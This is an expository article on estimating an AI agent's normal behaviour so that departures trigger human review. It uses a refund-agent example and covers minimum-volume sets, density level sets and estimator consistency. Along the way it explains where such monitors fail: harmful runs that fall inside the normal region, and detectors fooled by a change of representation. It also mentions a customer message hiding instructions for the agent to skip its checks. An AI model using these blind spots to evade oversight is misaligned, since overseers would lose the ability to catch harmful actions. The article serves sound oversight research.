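# Estimating an AI agent's normal behavior to trigger oversight

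## The idea of an alarm for unusual agent behavior

Anomaly detection means learning how a system normally behaves and flagging departures from that. Banks use it on card payments, and engineers use it on jet engines. It can also be used to oversee AI agents. The overseer records what an agent does while it works acceptably, uses those records to estimate the region of its normal behavior, and calls for a review when the agent leaves that region. The overseer then reads only a small part of the agent's work. Whether this is safe depends on how well the region can be estimated and on whether worrying behavior actually falls outside it.

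An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as tool calls, game moves or messages. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software by when their behavior is decided. A programmer decides what a program will do before it runs, while an agent chooses its actions as it runs, based on its goal, observations, memory and available tools. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on securing agents built on large language models, formally defines an agent as a policy, a rule that takes the objective and the history of interaction so far and returns the next action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one task.

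### Why the overseer needs an alarm

One person can follow one agent in some detail. But if a company runs 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, reading every action at ten seconds each takes about 278 hours, a full working day for 35 people. Foster therefore treats human attention as the scarce resource in oversight, and the overseer's problem as deciding which agents and actions to review. That decision needs a rule for escalation, which means passing a step or a whole trajectory to a human or a stronger system for review, help or a halt. Each escalation causes delay and takes up someone's attention, but failing to escalate risks an error that nobody can undo.

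Another AI system could, to some extent, do all the reading instead of people. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of up to 0.95 for language-model judges (F1 combines how many bad cases a detector catches with how many of its alarms are right, and 1 is perfect). The judges take 556 to 734 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 32 milliseconds for the small specialized detector that the paper proposes. Judging every step of a fifty-step task adds roughly half a minute. Many businesses could accept that delay, so the case against having a machine judge everything is much weaker than the case against having people read everything. The judges' accuracy is less certain than the delay. *TrajAD* (2026), another paper on detecting anomalies in agent trajectories, found that general-purpose models struggle to tell anomalous trajectories from normal ones.

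The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls the wider practice real-time failure detection and defines it as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behavior as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people it is supposed to help.

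Besides attention, most overseers also lack labelled examples of bad runs. With thousands of labelled runs of each kind, good and bad, an overseer could train an ordinary classifier to separate them and would have little need for a theory of what is normal. *TrajAD* notes that existing collections of agent trajectories mostly contain examples of tasks done properly, so it creates failures by perturbing good trajectories and completing them from there. This works, but the manufactured failures resemble the ones their makers thought of. Engineers who monitor jet engines have long had the same problem. They have plenty of vibration records from healthy engines, but perhaps only one record of a given fault and none of the faults that haven't happened yet.

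A one-class detector learns only from examples of normal behavior, so it can be trained even when examples of trouble are scarce. Its designers don't have to guess in advance what trouble will look like. However, the detector contains no information about trouble, only about what is usual.

### The procedure, with a refund agent

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, perhaps asks for a photograph of the damaged goods, and then pays or declines. The manager wants to hear about unusual cases before the agent pays.

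The manager starts by logging, say, 5,000 requests from a period in which the agent did its job acceptably. Somebody has to vouch for that period, because any unnoticed fraud during it becomes part of what counts as normal.

Next the manager turns each trajectory into a representation, a list of numbers of some fixed length d. Here d is 2: the number of tool calls and the refund in dollars. A request that took six calls and ended in a $45 refund becomes the point (6, 45). This throws away nearly everything, including the customer's wording, the order of the calls and the account that received the money, and no later step can recover it. Practical systems use far longer lists. The probability distribution that these points come from is the baseline distribution, or P. (The obvious name, "normal distribution", already belongs to the Gaussian bell curve.)

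Now the manager fits a region to the points. Large refunds take more calls than small ones because the agent checks more, so the points slope upward, from around $20 after four calls to around $400 after twelve. A $400 refund is normal, and so is a request that takes two calls, but a $400 refund after two calls is very unusual. Separate limits on the refund amount and the number of calls would allow it, so the manager needs a region that follows the slope to exclude it.

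A simple way to build such a region is to draw a disc around every logged point and include everything the discs cover. Dollars and calls first need a common scale, for example one where $40 counts as much as one call. The radius of the discs is the threshold. To choose it, the manager holds back 1,000 of the logged requests, measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbor among the other 4,000, and picks the distance that only ten of the 1,000 exceed, say 1.5. If future requests resemble the logged ones, about one ordinary request in a hundred will fall outside the region.

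*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) describes a method that seeks a "simple" region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with a probability the user sets in advance. The method learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. Many regions would meet the requirement, and the usual choice is the smallest, which statisticians call a minimum-volume set.

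The last step is to compare new behavior with the region. A request with five calls and a $60 refund is very close to several logged requests, so the agent continues. For the $400 refund after two calls, suppose the nearest logged request had nine calls and a $360 refund. The two requests differ by seven calls and one unit of $40, so the distance between them is √(7² + 1²), or about 7.1. That is well above 1.5, so the alarm goes off.

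Partnership on AI lists financial transactions among the actions that an agent cannot reverse, along with deleting data and sending communications. An alarm raised only after the trajectory is finished would reach the manager after the payment. The monitor in *TrajAD* checks the trajectory periodically as it grows, and if it finds an anomaly at one step, it halts the agent before the next. For the refund agent, the natural place for the check is just before the payment call, using the calls made so far and the proposed amount.

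The alarm doesn't identify the cause of the unusual behavior, so the reviewer has to find it. *TraceAegis* traces abnormal behavior to two sources, the user's input and the responses of the tools that the agent calls. In the shop, a customer's message might contain hidden instructions to skip the checks, or the order database might return the wrong record. Either could produce the point (2, 400), and so could a claim from a long-standing customer that a colleague had already approved by telephone.

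Three numbers measure how well such an alarm works, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the next 10,000 requests include 20 that need oversight, and the alarm goes off for 15 of those and for 100 of the other 9,980.

- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm: 100 out of 9,980, or 1%.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of cases needing oversight that raise an alarm: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
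- Precision is the share of alarms that concern cases needing oversight: 15 out of 115, or 13%.

The manager has read 115 cases instead of 10,000 and caught 15 of the 20 real problems. But seven in every eight alarms were false, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because real problems are rare. Widening the discs would reduce the false alarms but also let more of the 20 through.

### Where the idea came from

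Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, treated detecting abnormal behavior as estimating a support, which is roughly the set of all values that normal operation can produce. They assumed no particular shape for the support, which is what "nonparametric" means here. Their estimate, as *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) describes it, is a union of balls (discs in two dimensions) around the past observations. They proved that it converges to the true support as observations accumulate, provided the balls' radius shrinks to zero slowly enough.

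Computer security researchers reached a similar idea in a different way. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) wanted a computer to tell its own ordinary activity from an intruder's, much as an immune system tells the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. They monitored only programs that run with full privileges, because those can do the most damage and have a fairly narrow range of behavior.

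A whole run of a program rarely repeats exactly, but they found that the order of its system calls over short stretches does. They slid a small window along recordings of normal runs and noted, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later, and so on. In their worked example, the normal sequence is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close, and the window looks three places ahead. If the fourth call is replaced with another "open", four pairs appear that are not in the normal record. For example, "read" never had "open" two places after it. A sequence of that length allows 18 such comparisons, so the mismatch is 22%.

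Their main test was sendmail, a program that delivers mail. They wrote 112 messages to cover as many legitimate variations as they could think of, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. For windows of six calls, about 1,500 pairs described them all, and hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Ordinary runs of other programs mismatched this record on roughly 5 to 32% of comparisons. Attacks on sendmail itself mismatched much less often. One that gave a local user full control of the machine mismatched on 4.1% of comparisons, and one that abused an old mail alias to overwrite files mismatched on 0.3%.

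These encouraging results show that the attacks produced mismatches, but they give little indication of how often an innocent message would have done so too. Forrest and colleagues built the record so that their normal messages produced no mismatches, and they had not yet tried it on a mail server in everyday use. They also set no threshold, though they said a real system would need one. They called the results preliminary. Somayaji and Forrest's later paper, *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, describes a way to respond to anomalies. Their system, called pH, monitors every running process and delays or aborts its system calls when they look abnormal.

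The 1996 paper explicitly assumes that a program's system calls are locally consistent in normal operation and that exploiting a security hole produces some unusual short sequences of calls. It also describes attacks that the method would miss. Privileged programs behave normally when an intruder logs in with someone else's password, or grabs a file just before a program restricts access to it.

### The argument in five premises

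An alarm for AI agents needs those two assumptions and some more besides. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a stable baseline distribution.
2. A small region holds most of that distribution.
3. The overseer can estimate the region from the logs available.
4. The overseer can keep false alarms to a number that reviewers can handle.
5. Behavior that needs oversight falls outside the region.

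Forrest and colleagues had good reason to expect stable behavior because most programs have static code, with system calls at fixed places in it. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that works out a new course of action for each goal, so the first premise needs separate evidence. The premise can also fail because of changes outside the agent, since the shop's customers ask for different things after Christmas and a supplier may replace the agent's underlying model overnight.

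The second premise is that normal behavior is limited enough for unusual behavior to stand out. If normal use of sendmail had produced every possible sequence of six calls, no sequence could have counted as an anomaly. An agent that does many kinds of tasks is closer to that case than one that only handles refunds.

Even a stable and compact baseline helps only if the overseer can find it. Five thousand data points show the pattern fairly well when each has two variables. The third premise depends on whether they are also enough when each has a thousand, a question mathematicians have studied extensively. The fourth premise is partly about statistics and partly about staffing, because a team that can investigate 115 alarms a month may be unable to investigate 1,000.

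If the first four premises hold, the overseer has a reliable and practical detector of unusual behavior, but the fifth is needed for it to detect behavior that matters. The fifth is also in tension with the fourth, because widening the normal region to reduce reviewers' work leaves more room for bad behavior inside it. If a fraudster talks the refund agent into paying out $45 in six tool calls, the data point for that run falls where normal runs are most concentrated.

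## Support, density level sets and minimum-volume sets

To judge whether the manager's discs around logged refund requests estimate normal behavior well, we first need to know what they are supposed to estimate. The three candidates from statistics are the support of the baseline distribution, its density level sets and its minimum-volume sets. The last two usually coincide for well-behaved data. The support differs from both and is nearly useless for an agent built on a language model.

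### The support

The support of P, which Devroye and Wise estimated, is the smallest closed set that contains all of P's probability ("closed" means that the set includes its own boundary). An agent that keeps behaving as it did in the baseline period stays inside the support, so an overseer who knew the support exactly would never get a false alarm.

This does not work for agents built on language models, because they choose their actions by sampling. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word fragment) it could write next. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores, which makes them all positive, and divides by their total to get probabilities. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax with finite logits therefore gives positive probability to every token, and hence to every finite output that the generation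 rules permit.

A tool call is a string of tokens, so the agent has some chance of writing any call at any moment. The support therefore includes a $400 refund after two calls, a refund to a stranger's account, and everything the agent would do if a malicious message took control of it, so an alarm that triggers only outside the support would never go off.

Most of these outputs are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Wu and colleagues face the same difficulty when they study which problems a model can solve before and after training, since in principle the model can produce every correct answer. They replace the support with a threshold, counting a problem as accessible only if the model solves it with a probability above some positive number ε. An overseer needs a similar cutoff, because the support includes an action with a probability of one in a million and also one with a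 probability of 10⁻³⁰. In the company whose 200 agents take 500 actions a day each, the first turns up about every ten days and the second never does.

The exception is an agent whose developers truncate its sampling, which they often do to improve the text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Every other token gets probability zero, so there are some texts the agent can't write. But the set of allowed tokens depends on everything the agent has read so far. Customers can send any message they like, and a message that makes a fraudulent refund probable enough puts the tokens for that refund back in the allowed set.

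### The smallest region that holds a given share

The way out is to settle for the smallest region that holds at least a chosen share α of the probability, such as 0.99. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, write the definition as a minimization:

G*_α = arg min { μ(G) : P(G) ≥ α }

Here G ranges over practically every region one could describe, and P(G) is the probability that normal behavior falls in G. The size of G is μ(G), where the reference measure μ is usually ordinary length, area or volume. Setting α to 1 gives the support.

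With any α below 1, a share of up to 1 − α of normal behavior lies outside the region and raises false alarms, however well the overseer knows P. If the company with 200 agents judged every action with α = 0.99, it would get 1,000 false alarms a day.

The support of the standard Gaussian distribution in two dimensions is the entire plane, but the smallest region that holds a probability of 0.95 is a disc around the center. The region is a disc because the density at distance r from the center, (1/2π)e^(−r²/2), falls at the same rate in every direction. A disc of radius r holds a probability of 1 − e^(−r²/2). Setting this equal to 0.95 gives r = √(−2 ln 0.05), or about 2.45, and an area of about 18.8.

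A square can also hold 95% of the probability, but it needs an area of 20.0, with sides 2.24 from the center, because its corners cover points of low density. The point (2.2, 2.2) is inside the square with a density of only 0.0013, while (2.4, 0) is outside it with a density of 0.0089. Separate limits on calls and dollars had the same weakness for the refund agent. When the two coordinates rise together, as calls and dollars do, the disc becomes a tilted ellipse. If an agent does two quite different jobs, its region may be in two separate pieces.

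### Density level sets and excess mass

The comparison of the disc with the square suggests keeping the points where the density is high. Let f be the density of P, meaning probability per unit of μ. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) defines the density level set at λ as the set of points where f(x) > λ. For the Gaussian disc, λ is 0.05/(2π), or about 0.008.

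Level sets also solve an optimization problem of their own. The excess mass of a region G is

H(G) = P(G) − λμ(G)

One can read λ as a penalty on each unit of volume in a region, so that the region's excess mass is its probability minus its total penalty. Suppose requests fall into five cells of unit volume with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and λ is 0.12. The two most likely cells have an excess mass of 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. Adding the third raises it to 0.49, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.47. Adding a cell raises the excess mass exactly when the cell's density exceeds λ, so the level set has the greatest excess mass of any region.

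It follows that a level set is a minimum-volume set. Let L be the level set at λ, let α be its probability, and let G be any other region with P(G) ≥ α. Since L has the greatest excess mass, α − λμ(L) ≥ P(G) − λμ(G). Rearranging gives λ(μ(G) − μ(L)) ≥ P(G) − α ≥ 0, so G is at least as large as L.

The converse needs conditions, which Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues, in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, worked out. Scott and Nowak state the link between the two kinds of set as a lemma. When μ is ordinary volume, every α has a density level λ_α such that any minimum-volume set lies between two level sets:

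{f > λ_α} ⊂ G*_α ⊂ {f ≥ λ_α}

The outer two differ only in the points whose density is exactly λ_α. Usually these points take up no volume and all three sets coincide. The sets differ when the density has a plateau at that level. Rigollet and Vert give the example of a density equal to 1/2 everywhere between 0 and 1 and lower elsewhere. At λ = 1/2, the definition with ">" gives the empty set and the definition with "≥" gives the whole interval. A minimum-volume set with α = 0.3 can be any part of the interval with total length 0.6.

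The density of an agent's behavior could easily have a flat part. If the agent's requests arrive evenly around the clock and the overseer monitors the time of day, a 95% region has to leave out 72 minutes, and any 72 minutes would qualify, so the choice of which requests raise an alarm would be arbitrary. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) gives conditions that exclude this. If the density is bounded and has no flat parts, the minimum-volume set is unique (apart from sets of zero volume) and holds a probability of exactly α.

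The two definitions mostly lead to the same sets, but α is easier for an overseer to choose than λ. Unlike a density level, α sets the false-alarm rate, which the overseer can match to the number of reviewers. Scott and Nowak add that multiplying μ by a constant, such as by converting square inches to square feet, changes the level set at a given λ but not the minimum-volume set.

### Why the smallest region

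The false-alarm rate alone gives no reason to prefer small regions, because it depends only on α and many regions achieve it. In the Gaussian example, everything outside a disc of radius 0.32 around the center also holds 95% of the probability. An alarm based on that region would go off only for the most ordinary behavior, which seems perverse, but its false-alarm rate would still be 5%. Explaining what is wrong with this region requires some assumption about the anomalies.

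Suppose that anomalies are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10 around the center. The detection rate is the share of the square's area outside the normal region. This rate is 81% for the disc of area 18.8, 80% for the square region of area 20.0, and 0.3% for the region with a hole in the middle. When anomalies are spread evenly, shrinking the normal region always raises the detection rate, so the smallest region is best.

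Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. Let troublesome behavior have density q and normal behavior density f. Among all alarms with the same false-alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate goes off where the likelihood ratio q/f exceeds some threshold. Each small patch of space that the overseer puts under alarm adds false alarms in proportion to f and detections in proportion to q, so it makes sense to start with the patches where q/f is highest and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit. If q is constant, those are the patches where f is lowest, and the remaining normal region is a density level set. Scott and Nowak note that if μ is a probability distribution, the minimum-volume set is the acceptance region of the most powerful test of P against μ.

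μ therefore represents a belief about what trouble looks like, even if the overseer holds no such belief. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, write that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ", where ρ is the density level. They observe that many popular methods, including those based on nearest neighbors, implicitly take μ to be uniform. They also show that finding a level set is the same problem as training an ordinary classifier. The overseer labels the logged data "normal", adds artificial points drawn from μ with the label "anomalous", and weights the two groups in the ratio 1 to ρ. The best possible classifier then labels a point normal exactly where the density exceeds ρ. Minimizing the classifier's weighted error is equivalent to maximizing the excess mass.

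Designers of one-class detectors assume, mostly without noticing, that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever space they have chosen. This is a guess about what anomalies will look like, and it weakens the detectors' main attraction, which is that they seem not to require such a guess.

The assumption can be badly wrong. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, use the same lemma to show that a level set is optimal if anomalies are uniform over the support of the normal data, and they warn that it can otherwise perform arbitrarily poorly. Suppose the anomalies in the Gaussian example cluster around the center, with half the spread of normal behavior. An alarm outside the disc of radius 2.45 then detects about six anomalies in a million. The likelihood ratio is highest at the center, so the best normal region with a 5% false-alarm rate is the one that looked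 perverse, with the hole in the middle. It detects 19% of anomalies. The fraudster who asks for $45 after six ordinary calls is this kind of anomaly.

Blanchard and colleagues propose learning about anomalies from unlabeled data, such as recent runs that nobody has vetted. If a share π of these runs is anomalous, their density is (1 − π)f + πq, where f is the density of normal runs and q is the density of anomalous ones. Dividing by f gives (1 − π) + π(q/f), which increases with q/f. An overseer who trains a classifier to tell unvetted runs from vetted ones is therefore trying to build the best detector for the anomalies in the unvetted runs, even those that fall where normal behavior is common. For example, a series of fraudulent $45 refunds would show up as an excess of $45 refunds. But the method needs many anomalies, because the bound on its loss of detection grows in proportion to 1/π,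 which is 500 when 20 of 10,000 requests are bad.

### The effect of a change of scale

An overseer who accepts "evenly spread" must still choose the scale. Let X be the time the agent takes over a request, in units of the average time, and suppose X has an exponential distribution with density e^(−x). The density is highest at x = 0 and decreases as x grows, so the 95% minimum-volume set is the interval from 0 to −ln 0.05, or about [0, 3.0].

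Many analysts would take the logarithm of a duration first. The logarithm stretches the axis near zero, which lowers the density there, and compresses it at large values. The density of log X is xe^(−x). Its 95% set, converted back to durations, is about [0.04, 4.8]. The density cutoff is 0.05 on the plain scale and about 0.04 on the log scale.

| Duration | Density of X | Verdict | Density of log X | Verdict |
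|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | normal | 0.010 | alarm |
| 1 | 0.37 | normal | 0.37 | normal |
| 4 | 0.018 | alarm | 0.073 | normal |
| 6 | 0.0025 | alarm | 0.015 | alarm |

The plain-scale alarm flags a duration of 4 but not 0.01, while the other alarm does the reverse. Each alarm goes off for 5% of normal requests, but fewer than one in five of the flagged requests set off both. The difference matters for oversight because an agent that skips its checks will probably finish very fast, and the plain-scale alarm never flags a duration for being too short.

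Changing minutes to seconds has no such effect. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, explain that a linear change multiplies every density by the same constant and so leaves their order alone, while a non-linear change can reorder them. (The exchange rate between dollars and calls in the refund example is linear, so it doesn't affect the true minimum-volume set, though it does affect an estimate built from discs.)

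Kasieczka and colleagues work in particle physics, where researchers search collider data for events that known physics doesn't explain. They trained three detectors on artificial data in which both the background and the signal were Gaussian, with the signal shifted by one unit. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A bad reconstruction suggests an anomaly. The second was a normalizing flow, which estimates the density directly. Both did reasonably well on the original data. After a change of coordinates that made the background uniform, both failed to find the signal, and after a different change they systematically rejected it. The third detector had learned to separate pure background from a mixture containing 10% signal, much as Blanchard and colleagues recommend, and it did equally well in all three coordinate systems. Kasieczka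 and colleagues constructed these coordinates to show the most extreme cases. On realistic collider data, the effect was less dramatic but still not negligible.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalized the point. An invertible change of representation loses no information, so they propose that, given unlimited data, it shouldn't change which events count as anomalies. Methods that rank events by density violate this principle. Under mild conditions, for any chosen ranking, there is a continuous and invertible change of representation after which the densities follow that ranking. In one dimension, if f is the original density and s(x) is the desired density at the point x, the change is to replace x by the integral of f/s up to x. In two or more dimensions, a change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal point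 and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if normal behavior is perfectly Gaussian in an overseer's representation, the overseer can't be sure that the points far from the center are the ones to worry about.

Le Lan and Dinh largely concede that nobody chooses a representation in order to fool their own detector, but they point out that input features often come from systems that nobody fully understands from end to end. Their result rules out a guarantee that density will detect anomalies, but it doesn't show that density fails in a representation chosen with the likely anomalies in mind. They recommend making that kind of prior knowledge explicit. One way is to score each point by the ratio of f to a second density that describes the anomalies. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The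 overseer then has to state a guess about the anomalies openly instead of relying on the one implied by ordinary volume.

### What volume means for tool calls

The obvious way to measure the size of a set of tool-call sequences is to count them, since they have no geometric length or area. The density of a sequence is then its probability, and the minimum-volume set is the smallest set of sequences that covers a share α of the agent's runs.

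Top-p sampling builds such a list for single tokens. Hewitt and colleagues report that after the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, the list contains only "is" and excludes "was", which is also good English. A density level set that keeps, for example, every token with a probability above 0.0003 would allow more alternatives. But after the word "The", top-p sampling allows more than ten thousand continuations, and a fixed level would have to be impractically low to match that. They therefore chose a level that drops when many continuations are plausible. An overseer who judges each tool call given the previous ones has the same problem. A fixed share of the probability triggers alarms on reasonable alternatives when the agent is nearly certain what to do, and a fixed level triggers them on ordinary behavior when the agent has many options.

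If volume is the number of whole sequences, the smallest set may not be unique. Suppose an agent with 20 tools handles half of its requests with ten four-call routines, each accounting for 5% of runs. The other half need twelve-call investigations, which take a million equally likely forms. With α = 0.95, the smallest set contains the ten routines and any 900,000 of the million investigations.

The overseer might object to measuring volume by counting sequences, since 95% of all possible sequences of up to twelve calls have the full twelve, and trouble needn't be long. Suppose μ gives each length the same total weight instead. A single four-call routine now has a volume of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, while 100,000 investigations together have about 2 × 10⁻¹². Leaving out either removes 5% of the probability, but leaving out the routine reduces the volume far more. The 95% set therefore omits one of the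 ten most common things the agent does, and the alarm goes off every time the agent does it. This makes no sense as oversight, but it is statistically correct, because if trouble consists of random calls, it will match a given four-call routine far more often than any known form of a twelve-call investigation.

The overseer must also decide when two sequences count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh note that their change-of-variables argument doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but the choice of categories has a similar effect because it determines which inputs share a probability. If the overseer treats the amount as part of the call, refunds of $45.10 and $45.20 are different actions, and hardly any new run will match one of the 5,000 in the log. If the overseer leaves the amount out, a $400 refund after two calls is identical to a $20 one. A manager could sort refunds into a few bands,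 such as under $50, $50 to $200, and above $200, but the choice of bands is again a guess about where trouble would appear.

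## Whether the estimated region converges to the true one

Once an overseer has chosen a representation, a share α and a way to measure volume, the true region is fixed, but the overseer has to estimate it from the agent's logs. A method should at least find the region if the logs were unlimited, a property statisticians call consistency. Several methods have this property, but the refund manager's discs need a small change to have it.

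An estimated region G can be wrong in two ways. It may hold less probability than α, and the shortfall is its missing mass. It may also be larger than the true minimum-volume set, and the difference is its excess volume. Scott and Nowak add the two to get a single error:

E(G) = (μ(G) − μ*_α)₊ + (α − P(G))₊

Here μ*_α is the volume of the true set. The subscript + turns negative numbers into zero, so holding more probability than α does not lower E any further. A region that holds too little probability gives an overseer extra false alarms, and one with too much volume leaves extra room for bad behavior to go unnoticed. A method is strongly consistent if E tends to zero with probability 1 as the number of observations n grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution P.

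### Choosing the smallest region that fits the logs

Taking the smallest region that contains a share α of the logged points works only if the region's shape is limited. Otherwise, the region could be just the 5,000 logged points. This set contains the entire log and has an area of zero, so no region is smaller, but most new requests would fall outside it.

Scott and Nowak therefore fix a class 𝒢 of candidate regions in advance, such as all rectangles or all ellipses. Let P̂(G) be the empirical mass of G, meaning the share of logged points inside it. Their estimate is

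Ĝ = arg min { μ(G) : G in 𝒢 and P̂(G) ≥ α − φ }

In words, it is the smallest candidate whose empirical mass is at least α, give or take a tolerance φ.

The tolerance φ allows for error in the empirical mass P̂(G), which is only an estimate of P(G). If the overseer picks one region before looking at the logs, this error is small, typically about 0.001 with 5,000 logged points and a true mass of 0.99. But the method picks its region after looking at the logs, and it favors regions that contain more logged points than their true mass predicts. So φ has to cover the error for all the candidate regions at once. Scott and Nowak require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, P(G) and P̂(G) differ by no more than φ for every G in the class. If such a φ shrinks to zero as n grows, the empirical masses converge uniformly to the true ones.

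How large φ must be depends on how flexible the class is, and the usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the class can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given two points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and each point can be contained without the other. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. The class of all regions has infinite VC dimension, which is why the 5,000 isolated points caused trouble.

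There are infinitely many intervals, but a finite log can't tell most of them apart. A set of 5,000 points on a line has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and intervals pick out only about 12.5 million of those. In general, a class with VC dimension V picks out at most roughly nⱽ subsets. The chance that a sample is misleading about one region falls exponentially with n, so it easily outweighs a number of cases that grows only as a power of n. Scott and Nowak use the resulting tolerance

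φ = √( 32 (V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n )

which tends to zero for any finite V, although for rectangles, 5,000 requests and δ = 0.05 it is still a useless 0.50.

Their Theorem 3 turns any such tolerance into a guarantee. Let G° be the best candidate, the smallest region in the class whose true mass is at least α. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(Ĝ) ≥ α − 2φ and μ(Ĝ) ≤ μ(G°)

Suppose each candidate region's empirical mass is within φ of its true mass. The estimate Ĝ has an empirical mass of at least α − φ, so its true mass is at least α − 2φ. The best candidate G° has a true mass of at least α, so its empirical mass is at least α − φ, which qualifies it for selection. Since the method chose the smallest qualifying region, Ĝ can't be larger than G°.

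All of the sampling error ends up in the mass, so the method tends to produce regions that are too small. Scott and Nowak let the user shift the balance by changing the requirement on P̂(G). Requiring an empirical mass of α, with no tolerance, splits the error between mass and volume. Requiring α + φ ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the region's true mass is at least α, but adds some volume. An overseer short of reviewers might prefer this last option, but the required mass can't exceed 1, so with α = 0.99 it is only available once φ has fallen to 0.01.

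Scott and Nowak tried two of these versions on data simulated from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with α = 0.8 and between 100 and 1,000,000 observations. The version with no tolerance had a lower total error than the one with the full tolerance. In another experiment, one of their theoretically derived tolerances was too large to give meaningful results until they multiplied it by 0.01. The theory appears to greatly overestimate how far empirical masses deviate from the true ones, at least in two dimensions.

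### Letting the class grow with the logs

Theorem 3 compares the estimate with the best region in the class, which may still fit poorly. If an agent's normal behavior forms a crescent, the best rectangle includes a lot of empty space, and more logs won't help. No fixed class can give universal consistency, because a class flexible enough to approximate every shape has an infinite VC dimension, and the tolerance formula above then no longer applies.

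The way around this is a sequence of ever more flexible classes 𝒢¹, 𝒢², and so on, with the overseer moving along the sequence as logs accumulate. Let k(n) be the class in use after n observations and δ(n) the failure probability allowed at that stage. Scott and Nowak's Theorem 9 gives four conditions under which the method is strongly universally consistent:

- k(n) tends to infinity.
- The failure probabilities δ(n) have a finite sum.
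- The volume of the best candidate in 𝒢ᵏ tends to the true minimum μ*_α as k grows.
- The tolerance for the class in use tends to zero.

The third condition removes the excess volume and the fourth removes the missing mass. The second makes the convergence hold with probability 1, because by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many failures occur if their probabilities have a finite sum.

Histograms are the simplest case. Rescale the refund data to fit in a square with sides of length 1, divide each side into k equal parts, and let the candidates be all the regions made of whole cells. In d dimensions there are kᵈ cells and so 2^(kᵈ) candidates. For a finite class like this one, a simpler argument gives the tolerance

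φ = √( (kᵈ ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The tolerance tends to zero as long as the number of cells grows more slowly than n (and δ doesn't shrink too fast). The cells also get smaller, so they can trace any boundary more closely. Suppose the manager sets k to the fourth root of n. With 10,000 requests there are 100 cells, and with δ = 0.05 the tolerance is 0.06. With 100 million requests there are 10,000 cells and the tolerance is 0.006. The manager can easily find the estimate by sorting the cells by their number of logged requests and adding them to the region, fullest first, until it contains enough requests.

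This argument does not require the baseline distribution to be smooth, or even to have a density. This matters for agents because their behavior often mixes a few exactly repeated routines with more varied actions.

A second method chooses k automatically by minimizing μ(G) + 2φ, so it selects a finer grid only if the reduction in volume exceeds twice the increase in the tolerance φ. Scott and Nowak show that this does as well as if the best k were known in advance, up to a factor, provided that P has a density and that for every share α′ there is a minimum-volume set with a mass of exactly α′. When μ is a probability measure, the factor can be as large as 1 + 1/(1 − α), which is 101 for α = 0.99.

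### Unions of balls

Devroye and Wise's union of balls converges to the support if the balls' radius ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that nεᵈ grows without limit. The number of logged points in a typical ball is proportional to nεᵈ, so the balls increasingly overlap and the gaps between them close.

The refund manager's rule is set to cover 99% of the probability instead of the whole support. This keeps the false-alarm rate near 1%, but the region never converges to the minimum-volume set. Suppose requests fall in three zones of area 1, spread evenly within each, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The true 99% set consists of the first two zones and has an area of 2. The manager's rule raises an alarm if the disc around a new request contains no logged request. With a very large log, a disc that contains m logged requests on average is empty with probability of about e⁻ᵐ. For alarms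 on 1% of requests, the radius must make m about 0.7 in the rarest zone and 1.4 in the middle one. The rule then raises alarms on about half of the requests in the rarest zone and a quarter of those in the middle one, which together make up 1% of all requests (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.25).

The manager's region has holes covering a quarter of the middle zone, where every request should pass, and it covers half of the rarest zone, where every request should raise an alarm. Its area is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25. More logs make the holes smaller and more numerous, but the area stays at 2.25 because the radius shrinks too fast for nεᵈ to grow.

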